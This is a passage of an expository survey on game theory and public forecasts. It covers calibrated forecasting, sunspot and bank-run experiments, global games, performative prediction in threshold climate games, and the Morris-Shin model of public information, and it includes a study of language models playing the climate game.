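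The rule publishes a probability for every combination of actions. Each player rounds the forecast at random (0.8606 becomes 0.87 with a probability of 6 percent and 0.86 otherwise) and plays a best response to what the rounded forecast implies about the other players. Kakade and Foster proved that most of the published forecasts will be close to a Nash equilibrium, and that the frequencies of play approach an average of such equilibria. This result is stronger than Foster and Vohra's, because every average of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium but many correlated equilibria are not such averages.

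The difference comes from everyone reading the same forecast. Each crew rounds the forecast and then acts independently, so any connection between their choices comes from the forecast itself. Each forecast $f$ therefore leads to a specific pattern of independent choices, $\pi(f)$. If the forecaster uses $f$ often, calibration requires $f$ to be close to $\pi(f)$, and a forecast that equals the behaviour it produces is at least approximately an equilibrium. For the fishing crews, combined average earnings approach 40, and they cannot get the extra 3.3 that private recommendations would provide.

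The rule does not decide which Nash equilibrium people play, and Kakade and Foster allow for groups that move from one to another forever. It can also take a very long time to work, because the number of rounds it needs can grow exponentially with the number of players and actions. A joint forecast for the ten neighbours already has 1,024 probabilities. Hazan and Kakade prove in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* that a fast method of this kind is unlikely to exist, because it would also compute approximate Nash equilibria quickly. The theorems describe long-run play, so they help little in predicting what the neighbours will do in the first few months.

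### Random forecasts in markets and banks

Experimenters have tested whether people use a random announcement to coordinate on one of several equilibria. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, set up markets with five buyers and five sellers. Everyone's values and costs were high if the price reached 150 and low otherwise, so a high price and a low price could each be self-sustaining. Before each trading period, the traders heard either a high or a low forecast, depending on a public coin toss.

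When traders submitted their bids and offers at the same time, without seeing anyone else's, the price always followed the announcement of "high" or "low". When they could watch bids and offers come in, it did so only occasionally. Some traders earned more at the high price and others at the low one, and those who could watch the market could try to move the price to the level they preferred. When the announcement was "sunshine" or "rain", it had no effect, even when traders bid at the same time.

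In a bank run, following the announcement can be costly. Arifovic and Jiang (2014), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, gave each of ten participants a deposit of 1 in an experimental bank. Those who withdrew received a fixed payment, such as 1.54, as long as the bank had enough money. The bank then doubled whatever remained and divided it among those who had waited. If everyone waited, each received 2. When the payment was 1.54, those who waited received nothing if seven or more withdrew.

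Each round began with the message "The forecast is that 3 or more people will choose to withdraw" or the same message with "less" in place of "more". Participants read in the instructions that the messages were random and that the experimenter knew no better than they did what would happen. They played six practice rounds before the 50 paid rounds. Arifovic and Jiang had fixed the practice results in advance to agree with the messages.

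Arifovic and Jiang made waiting more or less risky by changing the payment for withdrawing. When the payment was 1.11, waiting was the better choice unless at least eight people withdrew, and all six groups soon waited whatever the message was. At 1.82, a single withdrawal removed the advantage of waiting, and all six groups ended up withdrawing. The messages had a strong effect only at 1.54, where the limit was three withdrawals. Four of the six groups switched between waiting and withdrawing as the messages changed, until the end. The other two followed the messages for 20 to 26 rounds, but too many people still withdrew for forecasts of few withdrawals to come true. These groups later withdrew whatever the message was.

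A forecast could therefore come true without being self-fulfilling. When the payment was 1.11, forecasts of few withdrawals came true, but people would have waited anyway.

Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,246 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia, in groups of 10 or of 78 to 90 people. They counted a group as following the announcements if at least 80 percent of its members did so in the last ten rounds. The table combines both experiments.

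| Experiment | Group size | Waiting pays if withdrawals are below | Groups that followed | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arifovic and Jiang | 10 | 80% | 0 of 6 | All waited |
| Arifovic and Jiang | 10 | 30% | 4 of 6 | Both withdrew |
| Arifovic and Jiang | 10 | 10% | 0 of 6 | All withdrew |
| Arifovic and colleagues | 10 | 50% | 0 of 6 | All waited |
| Arifovic and colleagues | 10 | 30% | 2 of 12 | 5 waited, 5 withdrew |
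| Arifovic and colleagues | 78–90 | 50% | 0 of 4 | All waited |
| Arifovic and colleagues | 78–90 | 30% | 0 of 8 | All withdrew |

Only two of the 12 small European groups at the intermediate risk ended up following their messages, compared with four of six groups in the earlier experiment. Six of the 12 had messages that tended to stay the same from round to round, as in the earlier experiment, but none of those six followed them. The two groups that did had messages that changed as unpredictably as coin tosses. The experiments show that people can coordinate on an uninformative forecast, but with so few groups, they give only a rough idea of how often.

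The effect of group size is clearer. Large and small groups began by withdrawing at similar rates, but only small groups settled on waiting when waiting was risky. One large group followed the messages for most of the session, until too few people waited after a forecast of few withdrawals. Arifovic and colleagues suggest that people in a large group are less sure what the others will do, and that each has less influence on the result. Standard theories of how groups choose an equilibrium predicted no difference between groups of 10 and groups of 80. Most real announcements reach far more than 80 people, so the results from small groups may overstate the effect of an uninformative announcement.

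A random announcement can also make coordination worse. In *Discoordination and Miscoordination Caused by Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Siebert and Yang (2017) had people in groups of three choose between a safe option and one that paid more if everyone in the group chose it. Announcements that pointed at random to one option or the other left some groups out of equilibrium.

People follow such signals most easily when the equilibria pay equally well. In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer had two players each choose a number from 0 to 100 and paid them more the closer their numbers were, with every matching pair paying the same. Without a signal, the players settled on 50, but when both saw the same random signal of 0 or 100, they chose that number. They did much the same with private signals that usually agreed, although this was not an equilibrium, because a player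 who was unsure what the other had seen would have done better to choose a number nearer the middle.

### When slightly different information leaves one equilibrium

Real announcements usually carry some information. Arifovic and Jiang mention a public letter from June 2008 in which US Senator Charles Schumer questioned whether the bank IndyMac was viable. Critics blamed the letter for a panic among the bank's depositors. Depositors could have reacted to the letter's information about the bank, or to what they thought other depositors would do after reading it.

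The two kinds of reaction are connected. In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that a game with several equilibria may be left with only one if people have slightly different information about the payoffs. Economists call games with this kind of information *global games*.

Suppose joining the bulk order costs each of the ten neighbours the same amount, but they do not know exactly how much. Each has a private estimate with a small random error. Before getting these estimates, they thought any cost about equally plausible, including costs above 3 or below zero (the supplier might pay people to join). If everyone knew the exact cost and it lay between 0 and 3, "all join" and "none join" would both be equilibria.

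Consider a neighbour whose estimate is $k$. This neighbour has no idea whether the others' estimates are higher or lower, so the number of others with lower estimates is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. In four of these ten cases, it is at least six. The argument then closes in on one cutoff from both sides:

1. **From below.** Anyone with an estimate below zero joins whatever the others do. Now suppose everyone with an estimate below $k$ joins. A neighbour at $k$ has at least a 40 percent chance of receiving the benefit of 3, which is worth at least 1.2. That neighbour therefore joins too if $k$ is below 1.2, so the cutoff can rise from 0 to 1.2.
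2. **From above.** Anyone with an estimate above 3 stays out. If everyone with an estimate above $k$ stays out, a neighbour at $k$ has at most a 40 percent chance of the benefit and stays out too if $k$ is above 1.2. The cutoff can therefore fall from 3 to 1.2.

However small the errors are, the only equilibrium is for people to join if their estimate of the cost is below 1.2 and stay out if it is above. When the errors are tiny, everyone joins if the true cost is 1 and nobody joins if it is 1.5, although each would gain 1.5 if all ten joined.

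The same reasoning suggests what depositors should do in the bank experiments. When the bank pays 1.11, a depositor who thinks that any number of the nine others is equally likely to withdraw expects 1.58 from waiting and 1.10 from withdrawing, and so should wait. At a payment of 1.54, the expected payoffs are 0.97 from waiting and 1.40 from withdrawing, so withdrawing is better. All the large groups withdrew at 1.54, but half of the small European groups that did not follow the messages settled on waiting. At 1.33, withdrawing is slightly better, with an expected payoff of 1.27 against 1.18 for waiting, yet all ten groups waited. Participants knew the payoffs exactly, so the experiments test the argument only as a rule of thumb for predicting which equilibrium people will choose. The rule works at the lowest and highest payments but fails at 1.33, where the expected payoffs are close.

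A public estimate of the cost can bring back several equilibria. It gives people a common reference point, so a neighbour whose private estimate is well above the published one can infer that most of the others have lower estimates. The neighbour at the cutoff then has some idea of what the others will do.

The condition is easiest to write down for a large group in which each person who joins receives the share of people who join, minus the cost. Let the published estimate be $y$, with precision $\alpha$ (one divided by the variance of its error), and let each private estimate have precision $\beta$. If the errors are normally distributed, people join when their best estimate of the cost, based on both sources, is below a cutoff $k$ that satisfies

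$$k=\Phi\bigl(\sqrt{\gamma}\,(k-y)\bigr),\qquad \gamma=\frac{\alpha^2(\alpha+\beta)}{\beta(\alpha+2\beta)}.$$

The left side is the expected cost for a person exactly at the cutoff. The right side is the share of others that this person expects will join, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\gamma$ is at most $2\pi$, or about 6.3, the right side never rises faster than the left, and there is exactly one solution whatever the published estimate is. If $\gamma$ is larger, there are three solutions for some published estimates.

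Suppose the published estimate is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.1. If private estimates have a standard error of 0.03, $\gamma$ is 4.7 and the only cutoff is 0.5. If private estimates are only as precise as the published one, $\gamma$ is 67 and there are three cutoffs: one close to 1, where practically everyone joins, one close to 0, where practically nobody does, and one at 0.5. When the published estimate becomes more precise, private estimates have to improve by a larger factor to guarantee a single equilibrium. Halving the public standard error from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the largest private standard error that guarantees one from about 0.034 to 0.009.

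People can stay as predictable as before when public information allows several equilibria. In 2004 Frank Heinemann and two colleagues tested groups of 15 people in a game about attacking a currency, where an attack succeeded only if enough people joined it. Participants mostly attacked when the state of the economy was beyond some threshold, whether they knew that state exactly or had only private estimates of it. Those who knew it exactly agreed more closely on the threshold, even though in theory their game had several equilibria.

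A trusted forecast of the group's behaviour has an even more direct effect than a public estimate of the cost. The argument for a single cutoff depends on the neighbours using their own estimates to work out what others will do, which they don't need to do if they fully believe a forecast of it. At a cost of 1, all ten would join if they relied on their own estimates alone, but if they believed a forecast that nobody would join, each would stay out and the forecast would come true.

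## Accuracy against welfare when a group must reach a threshold

If ten neighbours believe a forecast that nobody will join their bulk order, they all stay out, so the forecast is perfectly accurate but each of them misses a gain they could have had. In *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, Góis and colleagues asked how often the search for accuracy ends in such forecasts. They studied a game, simplified from an experiment about climate change, in which a group must reach a threshold to avoid a loss. They found that looking for stable, accurate predictions "can minimize social welfare with high probability".

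### Six students and a climate account

Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the experiment in 2008 as *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They divided 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account, and everyone then saw what the others had paid. If the account held at least €120 at the end, all six kept the rest of their money. If it held less, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing it, depending on the group.

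Ten groups played at each level of risk. The table shows how many succeeded, and what a student could expect to earn if each of the six paid €20 or if nobody paid.

| Risk of loss | Groups that succeeded | Earnings if all pay €20 | Expected earnings if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

At a risk of 10 percent, the groups were right not to reach the target, because reaching it would have cost more than the expected loss from missing it. At 90 percent, success was worth five times as much as doing nothing, yet half of the groups failed. Groups at this level of risk collected about €118 on average, so lack of effort was not the reason they failed.

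*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) works out the equilibria of this game for players who care only about their expected earnings. In one equilibrium, nobody pays anything. In the others, the group pays exactly €120 and nobody pays more than the risk times €40. Six people can raise €120 under that limit only if the risk is at least one half. At a risk of 90 percent, raising €120 and paying nothing are therefore both equilibria, so a student's best choice depends on what the other five will do.

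The students received no forecast. A later experiment came closer to providing one by letting people talk about their prospects. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes groups of 3, 7 and 11 people who faced the same choices, with a target of 20 units per person. Groups that could exchange simple messages about their mood and expectations kept investing even when they had fallen far behind. Large groups still succeeded less often than small ones.

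### The one missing cooperator

Góis and colleagues reduce the ten rounds to a single choice between cooperating and not cooperating. Each person starts with an endowment $B$, and cooperating costs a fraction $c$ of it. If at least $T$ people cooperate, everyone is safe. If fewer do, everyone loses the endowment with probability $r$. A person's expected payoff depends on how many of the others cooperate:

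| Cooperators among the others | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than $T-1$ | $(1-r)B-cB$ | $(1-r)B$ |
| Exactly $T-1$ | $B-cB$ | $(1-r)B$ |
| $T$ or more | $B-cB$ | $B$ |

Cooperating always costs $cB$. It makes a difference to the danger only in the middle row, where the group is one cooperator short and this person can supply the missing one. The gain there is $rB$. A person therefore cooperates if

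$$\Pr(\text{exactly } T-1 \text{ others cooperate})>\frac{c}{r}.$$

With $B=1$, $c=0.2$ and $r=0.4$, a person cooperates only if they think it more than 50 percent likely that the group is exactly one cooperator short of the threshold. Someone who is sure that the group will fail regardless, or that it will succeed without them, does not cooperate. Decisions to cooperate are complements up to a point and substitutes beyond it, like visits to the restaurant that is dull when empty and slow when full.

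### How retraining leads to failure

Suppose a forecaster publishes a list of who will cooperate, and everyone believes it completely. After each round, the forecaster publishes what people just did as the next forecast. This is repeated retraining, because the latest actions are the forecast with the smallest error on the latest data. The outcome depends on $n$, the number of people on the first list. Someone on the list expects $n-1$ others to cooperate, and someone not on it expects $n$.

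- **If $n=T$**, everyone on the list sees $T-1$ others and cooperates. Everyone else sees $T$ and does not. The forecast comes true and stays in place.
- **If $n=T-1$**, the people on the list see only $T-2$ others and stop cooperating. Everyone else sees $T-1$ and decides to supply the missing cooperator. In a group of $N$ people, $N-T+1$ of them do so at once.
- **If $n$ is any other number**, nobody sees exactly $T-1$ others, so nobody cooperates. The next forecast is that nobody will. If the group needs at least two cooperators, that forecast also comes true and stays in place.

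In a group of ten people that needs five cooperators, a first forecast of five sustains itself. A forecast of four makes the other six cooperate, and the new forecast of six then makes everyone stop. Any other first forecast leads immediately to zero cooperators. If the first forecast is equally likely to be any number from zero to ten, the group's probability of success is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

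Correct forecasts of five cooperators and of zero are equally accurate, but welfare is 9 if five people cooperate and 6 if nobody does. The 9 arises because all ten people keep their endowments and five of them pay 0.2. Zero cooperation is the worst outcome that can last under a correct forecast. Welfare would be even lower, at 5.2, if four people cooperated in vain, but that could not last if the forecast were correct.

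The figure of 1/11 depends on how the forecaster starts. If the forecaster tosses a coin for each of the ten people, the first list has exactly five names with a probability of 252/1,024, or about 25 percent. The probability of listing exactly the number needed falls to 4 percent if the ten people need eight, and to 8 percent for a hundred people who need fifty, so a large group is unlikely to start with exactly the number it needs by chance.

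Group size can also determine whether the group ever reaches the threshold of five. With nine people, a first forecast that four will cooperate makes the other five cooperate instead, which is exactly enough, and the group is safe from then on. With eight people, the same forecast makes the other four cooperate. The next forecast names those four, so the first four cooperate instead, and the two halves of the group alternate forever. Four people cooperate every time without the group reaching five, and every forecast is wrong about all eight.

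The neighbours with the bulk order had better odds. Any first forecast of seven or more led to success, because an extra member did not take away anyone else's reason to join. In the threshold game, by contrast, a forecast fails if it is either too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The standard guarantees for retraining, which Farina and Perdomo summarize, do not apply when people react this strongly. Adding a sixth name to a list of five makes all five cooperators stop. Retraining still settles within two rounds among the ten people, faster than for the loan applicants, but the outcome it settles on is a problem.

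### A row of three houses

When everyone in a group affects everyone else, a correct forecast can lead to the best outcome, though retraining seldom finds that forecast. Góis and colleagues place people in a network, where each person's safety depends only on their own action and their neighbours' actions. In some of these networks, no correct forecast keeps everyone safe.

Ida, Jon and Kim live in a row of three houses, with Jon in the middle. A house is safe from flooding if at least two of its owner and next-door neighbours clear their drains. Otherwise it floods with probability 0.3. Clearing a drain costs 0.2, and an unflooded house is worth 1.

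Ida and Kim each have only one neighbour, Jon, so they clear their drains if they expect him to clear his. Jon has two neighbours, so he clears his drain only if he expects exactly one of them to clear theirs. All three houses are safe only if all three people clear their drains. But if Jon believes a forecast that all three will, he leaves the work to Ida and Kim, and each of their houses is then one cleared drain short of being safe.

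The only correct forecast is that nobody will clear a drain, and repeated retraining leads to it from any of the eight possible first forecasts. Welfare is 2.1 when nobody clears a drain, compared with 2.4 when all three do.

A forecaster can get all three to act by predicting that Ida and Jon will act but Kim won't. Ida and Kim each act because they expect Jon to. Jon acts because he expects help from Ida and none from Kim. The forecast is wrong about Kim, but all three houses are safe.

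### Trust has to be earned

If the forecast is wrong about Kim every day, Jon will eventually notice. Góis and colleagues therefore let people decide how far to trust a forecast from its past accuracy, and they describe these people as Bayesian. A Bayesian reader treats the forecast and their own expectation as two rival explanations of what others do, and shifts weight towards whichever made the observed actions more probable. If $\tau$ is trust before the reader sees those actions and $\tau'$ is trust afterwards, then

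$$\frac{\tau'}{1-\tau'}=\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{actions if the forecast is reliable})}{\Pr(\text{actions if the reader's own expectation is right})}.$$

Suppose a reliable forecast is right about each person 90 percent of the time, and people who disregard it think each neighbour is equally likely to act or not. A correct forecast about one neighbour then multiplies the ratio $\tau/(1-\tau)$ by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

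Given the false forecast, Jon puts the probability that exactly one neighbour will act at 82 percent if the forecast is reliable and 50 percent if it is not. He acts only if his overall probability exceeds $c/r$, which is two thirds, so his trust in the forecast must be above 52 percent. Suppose his trust starts at 90 percent and the forecaster uses the false forecast whenever it will work.

| Day | Jon's trust beforehand | Forecast | People who clear their drains |
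|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Ida and Jon | All three |
| 2 | 76% | Ida and Jon | All three |
| 3 | 54% | Ida and Jon | All three |
| 4 | 30% | Nobody | Nobody |
| 5 | 58% | Ida and Jon | All three |
| 6 | 33% | Nobody | Nobody |
| 7 | 61% | Ida and Jon | All three |

Each false forecast is right about Ida and wrong about Kim, which lowers Jon's trust. After three days he no longer trusts the forecasts enough to act. The forecaster can restore his trust by correctly forecasting a day on which nobody acts, and then use that trust to get another day of cooperation, so the group alternates between safety and danger. Ida and Kim never find a mistake because they see only what Jon does, and the forecast is always right about him.

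A forecast can influence only people who believe it. A forecaster who wants high welfare over many days therefore has to be accurate on some of them, even when accuracy lowers welfare that day.

In the group of ten, trust and welfare can support each other. Suppose people who disregard the forecast think each of the others is equally likely to cooperate or not. They then put the chance that exactly four of the nine others cooperate at about 0.246. If trust is $\tau$, a person named in a forecast of five cooperators cooperates when $\tau+0.246(1-\tau)$ exceeds 0.5, which requires trust above 34 percent. Above that level, the forecast comes true and trust rises, but if trust is only 20 percent, the forecast fails and trust falls further. When trust is too low, the forecaster would do better to predict failure correctly until it has risen enough, and only then name five cooperators.

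Trust can also rise and fall when no one is trying to steer people's behaviour. When a projection of many infections proves wrong because people stayed at home, they pay less attention to the next one. That projection may then come true because they ignored it, which restores their trust and starts the cycle again.

### Accuracy and steering in one gradient

A learning algorithm improves a forecast in small steps by following the *gradient*, the slope of its objective. Let $f$ be a forecast share of cooperators and $y(f)$ the share that results from it. The slope of the squared error has two parts:

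$$\frac{d}{df}\bigl(y(f)-f\bigr)^2=\underbrace{-2\bigl(y(f)-f\bigr)}_{\text{accuracy}}+\underbrace{2\bigl(y(f)-f\bigr)\,y'(f)}_{\text{steering}}.$$

Retraining follows only the accuracy part, which treats the outcome as fixed. The slope of welfare $W$, which is $W'(y)\,y'(f)$, consists entirely of steering.

Suppose 20 percent of people cooperate after a forecast of zero, and each additional point in the forecast raises cooperation by half a point. The share who cooperate is then $y=0.2+0.5f$, where $f$ is the forecast, and the correct forecast is 40 percent. If the forecaster instead minimizes the squared error minus $\lambda$ times the share who cooperate, where $\lambda$ is the weight on cooperation, the best forecast is $0.4+\lambda$.

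| Weight on cooperation ($\lambda$) | Forecast | Share who cooperate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 45% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 60% | 20 |

These pairs of cooperation and error form a *frontier*, along which the forecaster can get more cooperation only by accepting a larger error. At a forecast of 60 percent, the accuracy part of the slope pulls the forecast down with a strength of 0.2. Steering pulls it up with equal strength, half through the squared error and half through the value of cooperation.

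To compute the steering part, the forecaster has to know $y'(f)$, how strongly people react to a change in the forecast. This cannot be estimated from data collected under a single forecast. In the threshold game, behaviour also changes in jumps, so $y'(f)$ is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. A gradient method then needs a smoother model of behaviour, in which people become gradually more likely to cooperate as their chance of being decisive rises.

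Góis and colleagues tested these ideas in simulated networks of 20 people, with various thresholds. Their predictors learned from the outcomes that their own forecasts had produced. Training for accuracy alone tended to end in correct forecasts of failure. Graph neural networks, which use the links between people to account for who affects whom, did not solve the problem by themselves. Knowing the links helps a forecaster predict what people will do, but a correct forecast of failure is already as accurate as a correct forecast of success.

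Results improved when the forecaster knew how people formed beliefs and updated their trust. Góis and colleagues could then calculate the steering part of the gradient and trace a frontier between accuracy and welfare. They treat this as *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that designs rules to produce a desired outcome. Here the designer changes only what people read about one another, not the costs or risks.

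The simulated people behaved exactly as the forecaster's model assumed. The frontier therefore shows what a forecaster with perfect knowledge of behaviour could achieve.

### If people react one at a time

The retraining theorem assumes that everyone reacts to the same forecast at the same moment. A forecast of six therefore fails, because all six people see that they are not needed and stop.

Suppose instead that one person, chosen at random, reacts to each forecast, and the forecaster updates the list before the next person reacts. If the list has six people, one stops, and the remaining five see that they are needed. Lists of seven to ten shrink to five in the same way. If the list has four people, the group succeeds if one of the six other people reacts first and fails if one of the four does. Lists of three or fewer still shrink to zero. If the eleven possible first lists are equally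 likely, the probability of success rises from 9 percent to 60 percent.

One-at-a-time reactions must settle somewhere because the threshold game is a *potential game*. In such a game, a single function of everyone's actions rises whenever one person switches to a better action, and by exactly as much as that person gains. The group cannot go round in circles, since the function would have to rise at every step and still end where it began. For the ten people, the function is

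$$-0.2\times(\text{number of cooperators})-0.4\ \text{ if the group fails}.$$

The function equals $-1.0$ with five cooperators and $-0.4$ with none. Both are local peaks, and the peak with no cooperators, where the group fails, is higher even though welfare is lower there. The function includes the danger only once, because each person weighs only their own loss, while welfare includes it ten times.

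Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, studied potential games with random payoffs. They proved that two players with many possible actions who react simultaneously almost always end up alternating between two combinations of actions, neither of which is an equilibrium. Ana and Ben alternate like this if an app first forecasts that both will take the main road. In simulations with three or more players, simultaneous reactions reached an equilibrium more reliably as the number of actions grew. A more gradual learning method was much slower but tended to reach equilibria with moderately higher payoffs.

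Outside potential games, taking turns does not guarantee that people reach an equilibrium. According to *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (2021), the share of games in which people who move in a fixed rotation reach an equilibrium falls towards zero as games get larger. If the order is random and there are more than two players, the share approaches one among games that have an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. A forecaster would therefore want to know when people read the forecast as well as how they react to it.

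### Chances, totals and uncertain thresholds

A public forecast typically gives a total or a probability and rarely names the people who will act. Readers therefore have to work out for themselves how likely their own action is to decide whether the group reaches the threshold.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the ten people a 4/9 chance of cooperating, so that everyone expects four cooperators among the nine others. The chance that there are exactly four is

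$$\binom{9}{4}\left(\frac49\right)^4\left(\frac59\right)^5\approx 0.26.$$

With $c=0.2$ and $r=0.4$, people need a chance of being decisive above 50 percent to cooperate, so nobody does. No forecast that gives everyone the same probability can change this, because under such a forecast that chance is at most 26 percent.

The opposite happens if cooperation requires less or the danger is greater. Let $c$ be 0.1 and $r$ be 0.6, so that $c/r$ is 1/6. The 26 percent chance of being pivotal now exceeds $c/r$, so all ten members cooperate after a forecast of 44 percent. Any forecast between about 30 and 60 percent makes everyone cooperate, and any forecast outside that range makes everyone stay out. With retraining, the forecast therefore goes from 44 percent to 100 percent and then to zero.

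A forecaster who kept publishing 44 percent would keep all ten people cooperating, for a welfare of 9. The correct forecast of zero gives a welfare of 4. But the higher welfare would last only if people kept believing a forecast that is wrong every day, which Bayesian readers would not do.

The group may also be unsure where the threshold is. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experiments in which groups almost always avoided a catastrophe if they knew the threshold. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, but uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did little harm.

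The condition for cooperating explains why. Suppose the ten people think the group is equally likely to need four, five or six cooperators. Whatever the forecast, a person's chance of being the one missing cooperator is at most one third. When $c/r$ is one half, a list of five names no longer gets anyone to cooperate, however much people trust it. When $c/r$ is 1/6, a chance of one third is enough, and the highest correct forecast is six cooperators. A forecaster of the group's behaviour can therefore do little if people lack a good estimate of how many cooperators the group needs.

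### Whether anyone behaves like the model

In the model, people react to a forecast only because it changes what they expect of others, and they ignore the forecast about themselves. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In its experiments, the mere presence of a supposed AI prediction led people to give up a guaranteed reward, without any strategic reason or social pressure. The AI systems made no actual predictions, so the effect came from people's ideas about AI.

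People's reactions to being named in a forecast could make success much more likely. Suppose those on the forecaster's list feel an obligation to cooperate that outweighs the cost of 0.2. In the group of ten, every forecast is then correct except a forecast of four cooperators. That forecast leads the other six to cooperate as well, and the next forecast, of ten, is correct and persists. With this obligation, retraining ends in success from seven of the eleven possible first forecasts. If people instead resented being on the list and refused to cooperate, no forecast that named a cooperator could be correct.

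Huynh and colleagues tested language models in Milinski's original game, varying the risk from zero to certainty. They used one model from each of five developers, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and a group usually consisted of six copies of one model. Four of the five models contributed roughly the equal share of 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and there was nothing to protect. In the original experiment, groups of students were much less likely to reach the target when the risk was lower.

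In separate questions, several models correctly identified which of two strategies had the higher expected payoff at each level of risk but kept paying the same amount, so misunderstanding the game does not fully explain their behaviour. Huynh and colleagues also told the models that only their own payoff mattered. This reduced most models' payments at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna changed from paying little at low risk to paying the equal share at high risk.

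Huynh and colleagues then put one model at a time in a group with five scripted partners. The group could not reach the target when the partners never contributed, and reached it without the model's help when they always contributed the maximum. The best response in both cases was to contribute nothing, but no model did so. Two kept contributing even after the outcome was settled.

A forecaster who assumed best responses would get these agents badly wrong. At a risk of 10 percent, the forecaster would predict no payments, but the group would reach the target. Accuracy would also relate differently to welfare. Because the agents hardly respond to what others do, a forecast would probably not change their payments much, and success would be easy to forecast correctly. But the group would be worse off for cooperating so much, since each agent would keep 20 units when it could have expected 36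 by paying nothing.

This regular behaviour is also fragile when a group mixes two different models. One agent that stopped contributing in the last round often made the group fail if the others had contributed exactly their share. Groups that had contributed more than their share could make up the shortfall. The equilibrium in which the group contributes exactly the target is the most efficient way to succeed, but it leaves no room for a mistake. The same is true of a forecast that names exactly five cooperators.

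A list of five cooperators would also need all five to react the same way, but the road experiment of Ezaki and colleagues showed that people do not all react alike.

### Work since 2025

The paper appeared in 2025 in the proceedings of AISTATS, a machine learning conference. Later work has cited its result more often than built on it, and no direct extension seems to have appeared by late 2026. Fybish and Susnjak mention it in one sentence of their review, as work on connected outcomes and the risk of poor collective results when models are accurate. Mahrous and Di Pietro's newer theory is about interacting predictors instead.

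*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) is more closely related. It considers several groups of users who share one classifier, a predictor that sorts cases into categories. A group grows if the classifier is accurate for its members, and the classifier is then retrained on the new mix of users, so each group's growth affects how accurate the classifier is for the others. With unlimited data and computing power, this process tends to favour the group that is already best served, but more realistic limits can allow groups to coexist. These groups affect each other only through the classifier, whereas people who face a common threshold would affect each other even without a shared predictor.

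The most useful missing study would be an experiment in which people must reach a threshold and can see public forecasts of their group's behaviour. Milinski's students played the climate game without a forecaster, and the drivers in Ezaki and colleagues' study received a public message but had no threshold to reach. Researchers could add forecasts of the group's payments to the climate game, some accurate and some not. They could then measure how much trust people lose after each error and whether people cooperate when the forecast is that the group will be one person short.

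## When a more precise public forecast leaves people worse off

In the threshold game, an accurate forecast could lead a group to the worse of two equilibria. A truthful forecast can also lower welfare when there is only one equilibrium, and a more precise one can lower it further.

This cannot happen to someone whose payoff depends only on their own action. Suppose a farmer reads a free weather forecast $s$ before choosing a crop $a$. If the farmer uses the forecast well, then

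$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl(u(a)\mid s\bigr)\Bigr]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}\,u(a).$$

The left side is the average payoff from choosing after reading the forecast, and the right side is the payoff from choosing without it. The farmer could always ignore the forecast and plant the same crop as before, so the forecast does no harm on average. A member of a group can also ignore a forecast, but the other members may still respond to it.

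### An estimate that everyone leans on too much

Morris and Shin (2002) built an influential model of this problem in *Social Value of Public Information*. Suppose many investors each put a price $a_i$ on a company whose true value is $\theta$. An investor wants to be close to the true value, but also closer to other investors' prices than they are to one another's:

$$u_i=-(1-r)(a_i-\theta)^2-r\,(L_i-\bar L).$$

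$L_i$ is the average squared distance between investor $i$'s price and everyone else's, and $\bar L$ is the average of $L_i$ over all investors. The weight $r$, between 0 and 1, measures how much investors care about matching one another. Because of $\bar L$, the gains and losses from matching cancel out across investors, so the group as a whole loses only from the average squared gap between prices and the true value.

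Each investor has a private estimate $x_i$ with precision $\beta$ (one divided by the variance of its error), and a newspaper publishes an estimate $y$ with precision $\alpha$. The newspaper's estimate is also a public forecast of the group's behaviour, because someone who has read only the newspaper should expect the average price to be $y$ too.

An investor's best response is $(1-r)$ times the value they expect plus $r$ times the average price they expect. If the others give their private estimates a weight of $k$, the average price is $k\theta+(1-k)y$. The best response to this gives the private estimate a weight of $\beta(rk+1-r)/(\alpha+\beta)$. In equilibrium this must equal $k$, which leaves the newspaper with a weight of

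$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-r)\beta}.$$

Someone who cared only about the true value would give it $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is less. Investors lean on the newspaper because it tells them more about other investors' prices than their own research does. The newspaper's error then enters everyone's price at once. The group's loss is

$$\frac{\alpha+(1-r)^2\beta}{\bigl(\alpha+(1-r)\beta\bigr)^2},$$

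and it rises with the newspaper's precision whenever $\alpha/\beta<(2r-1)(1-r)$. The table shows the case of $r=3/4$ and $\beta=1$.

| Newspaper's precision | Weight investors give it | Best weight for the group | Loss | Loss with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
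| 2 | 89% | 67% | 0.41 | 0.33 |

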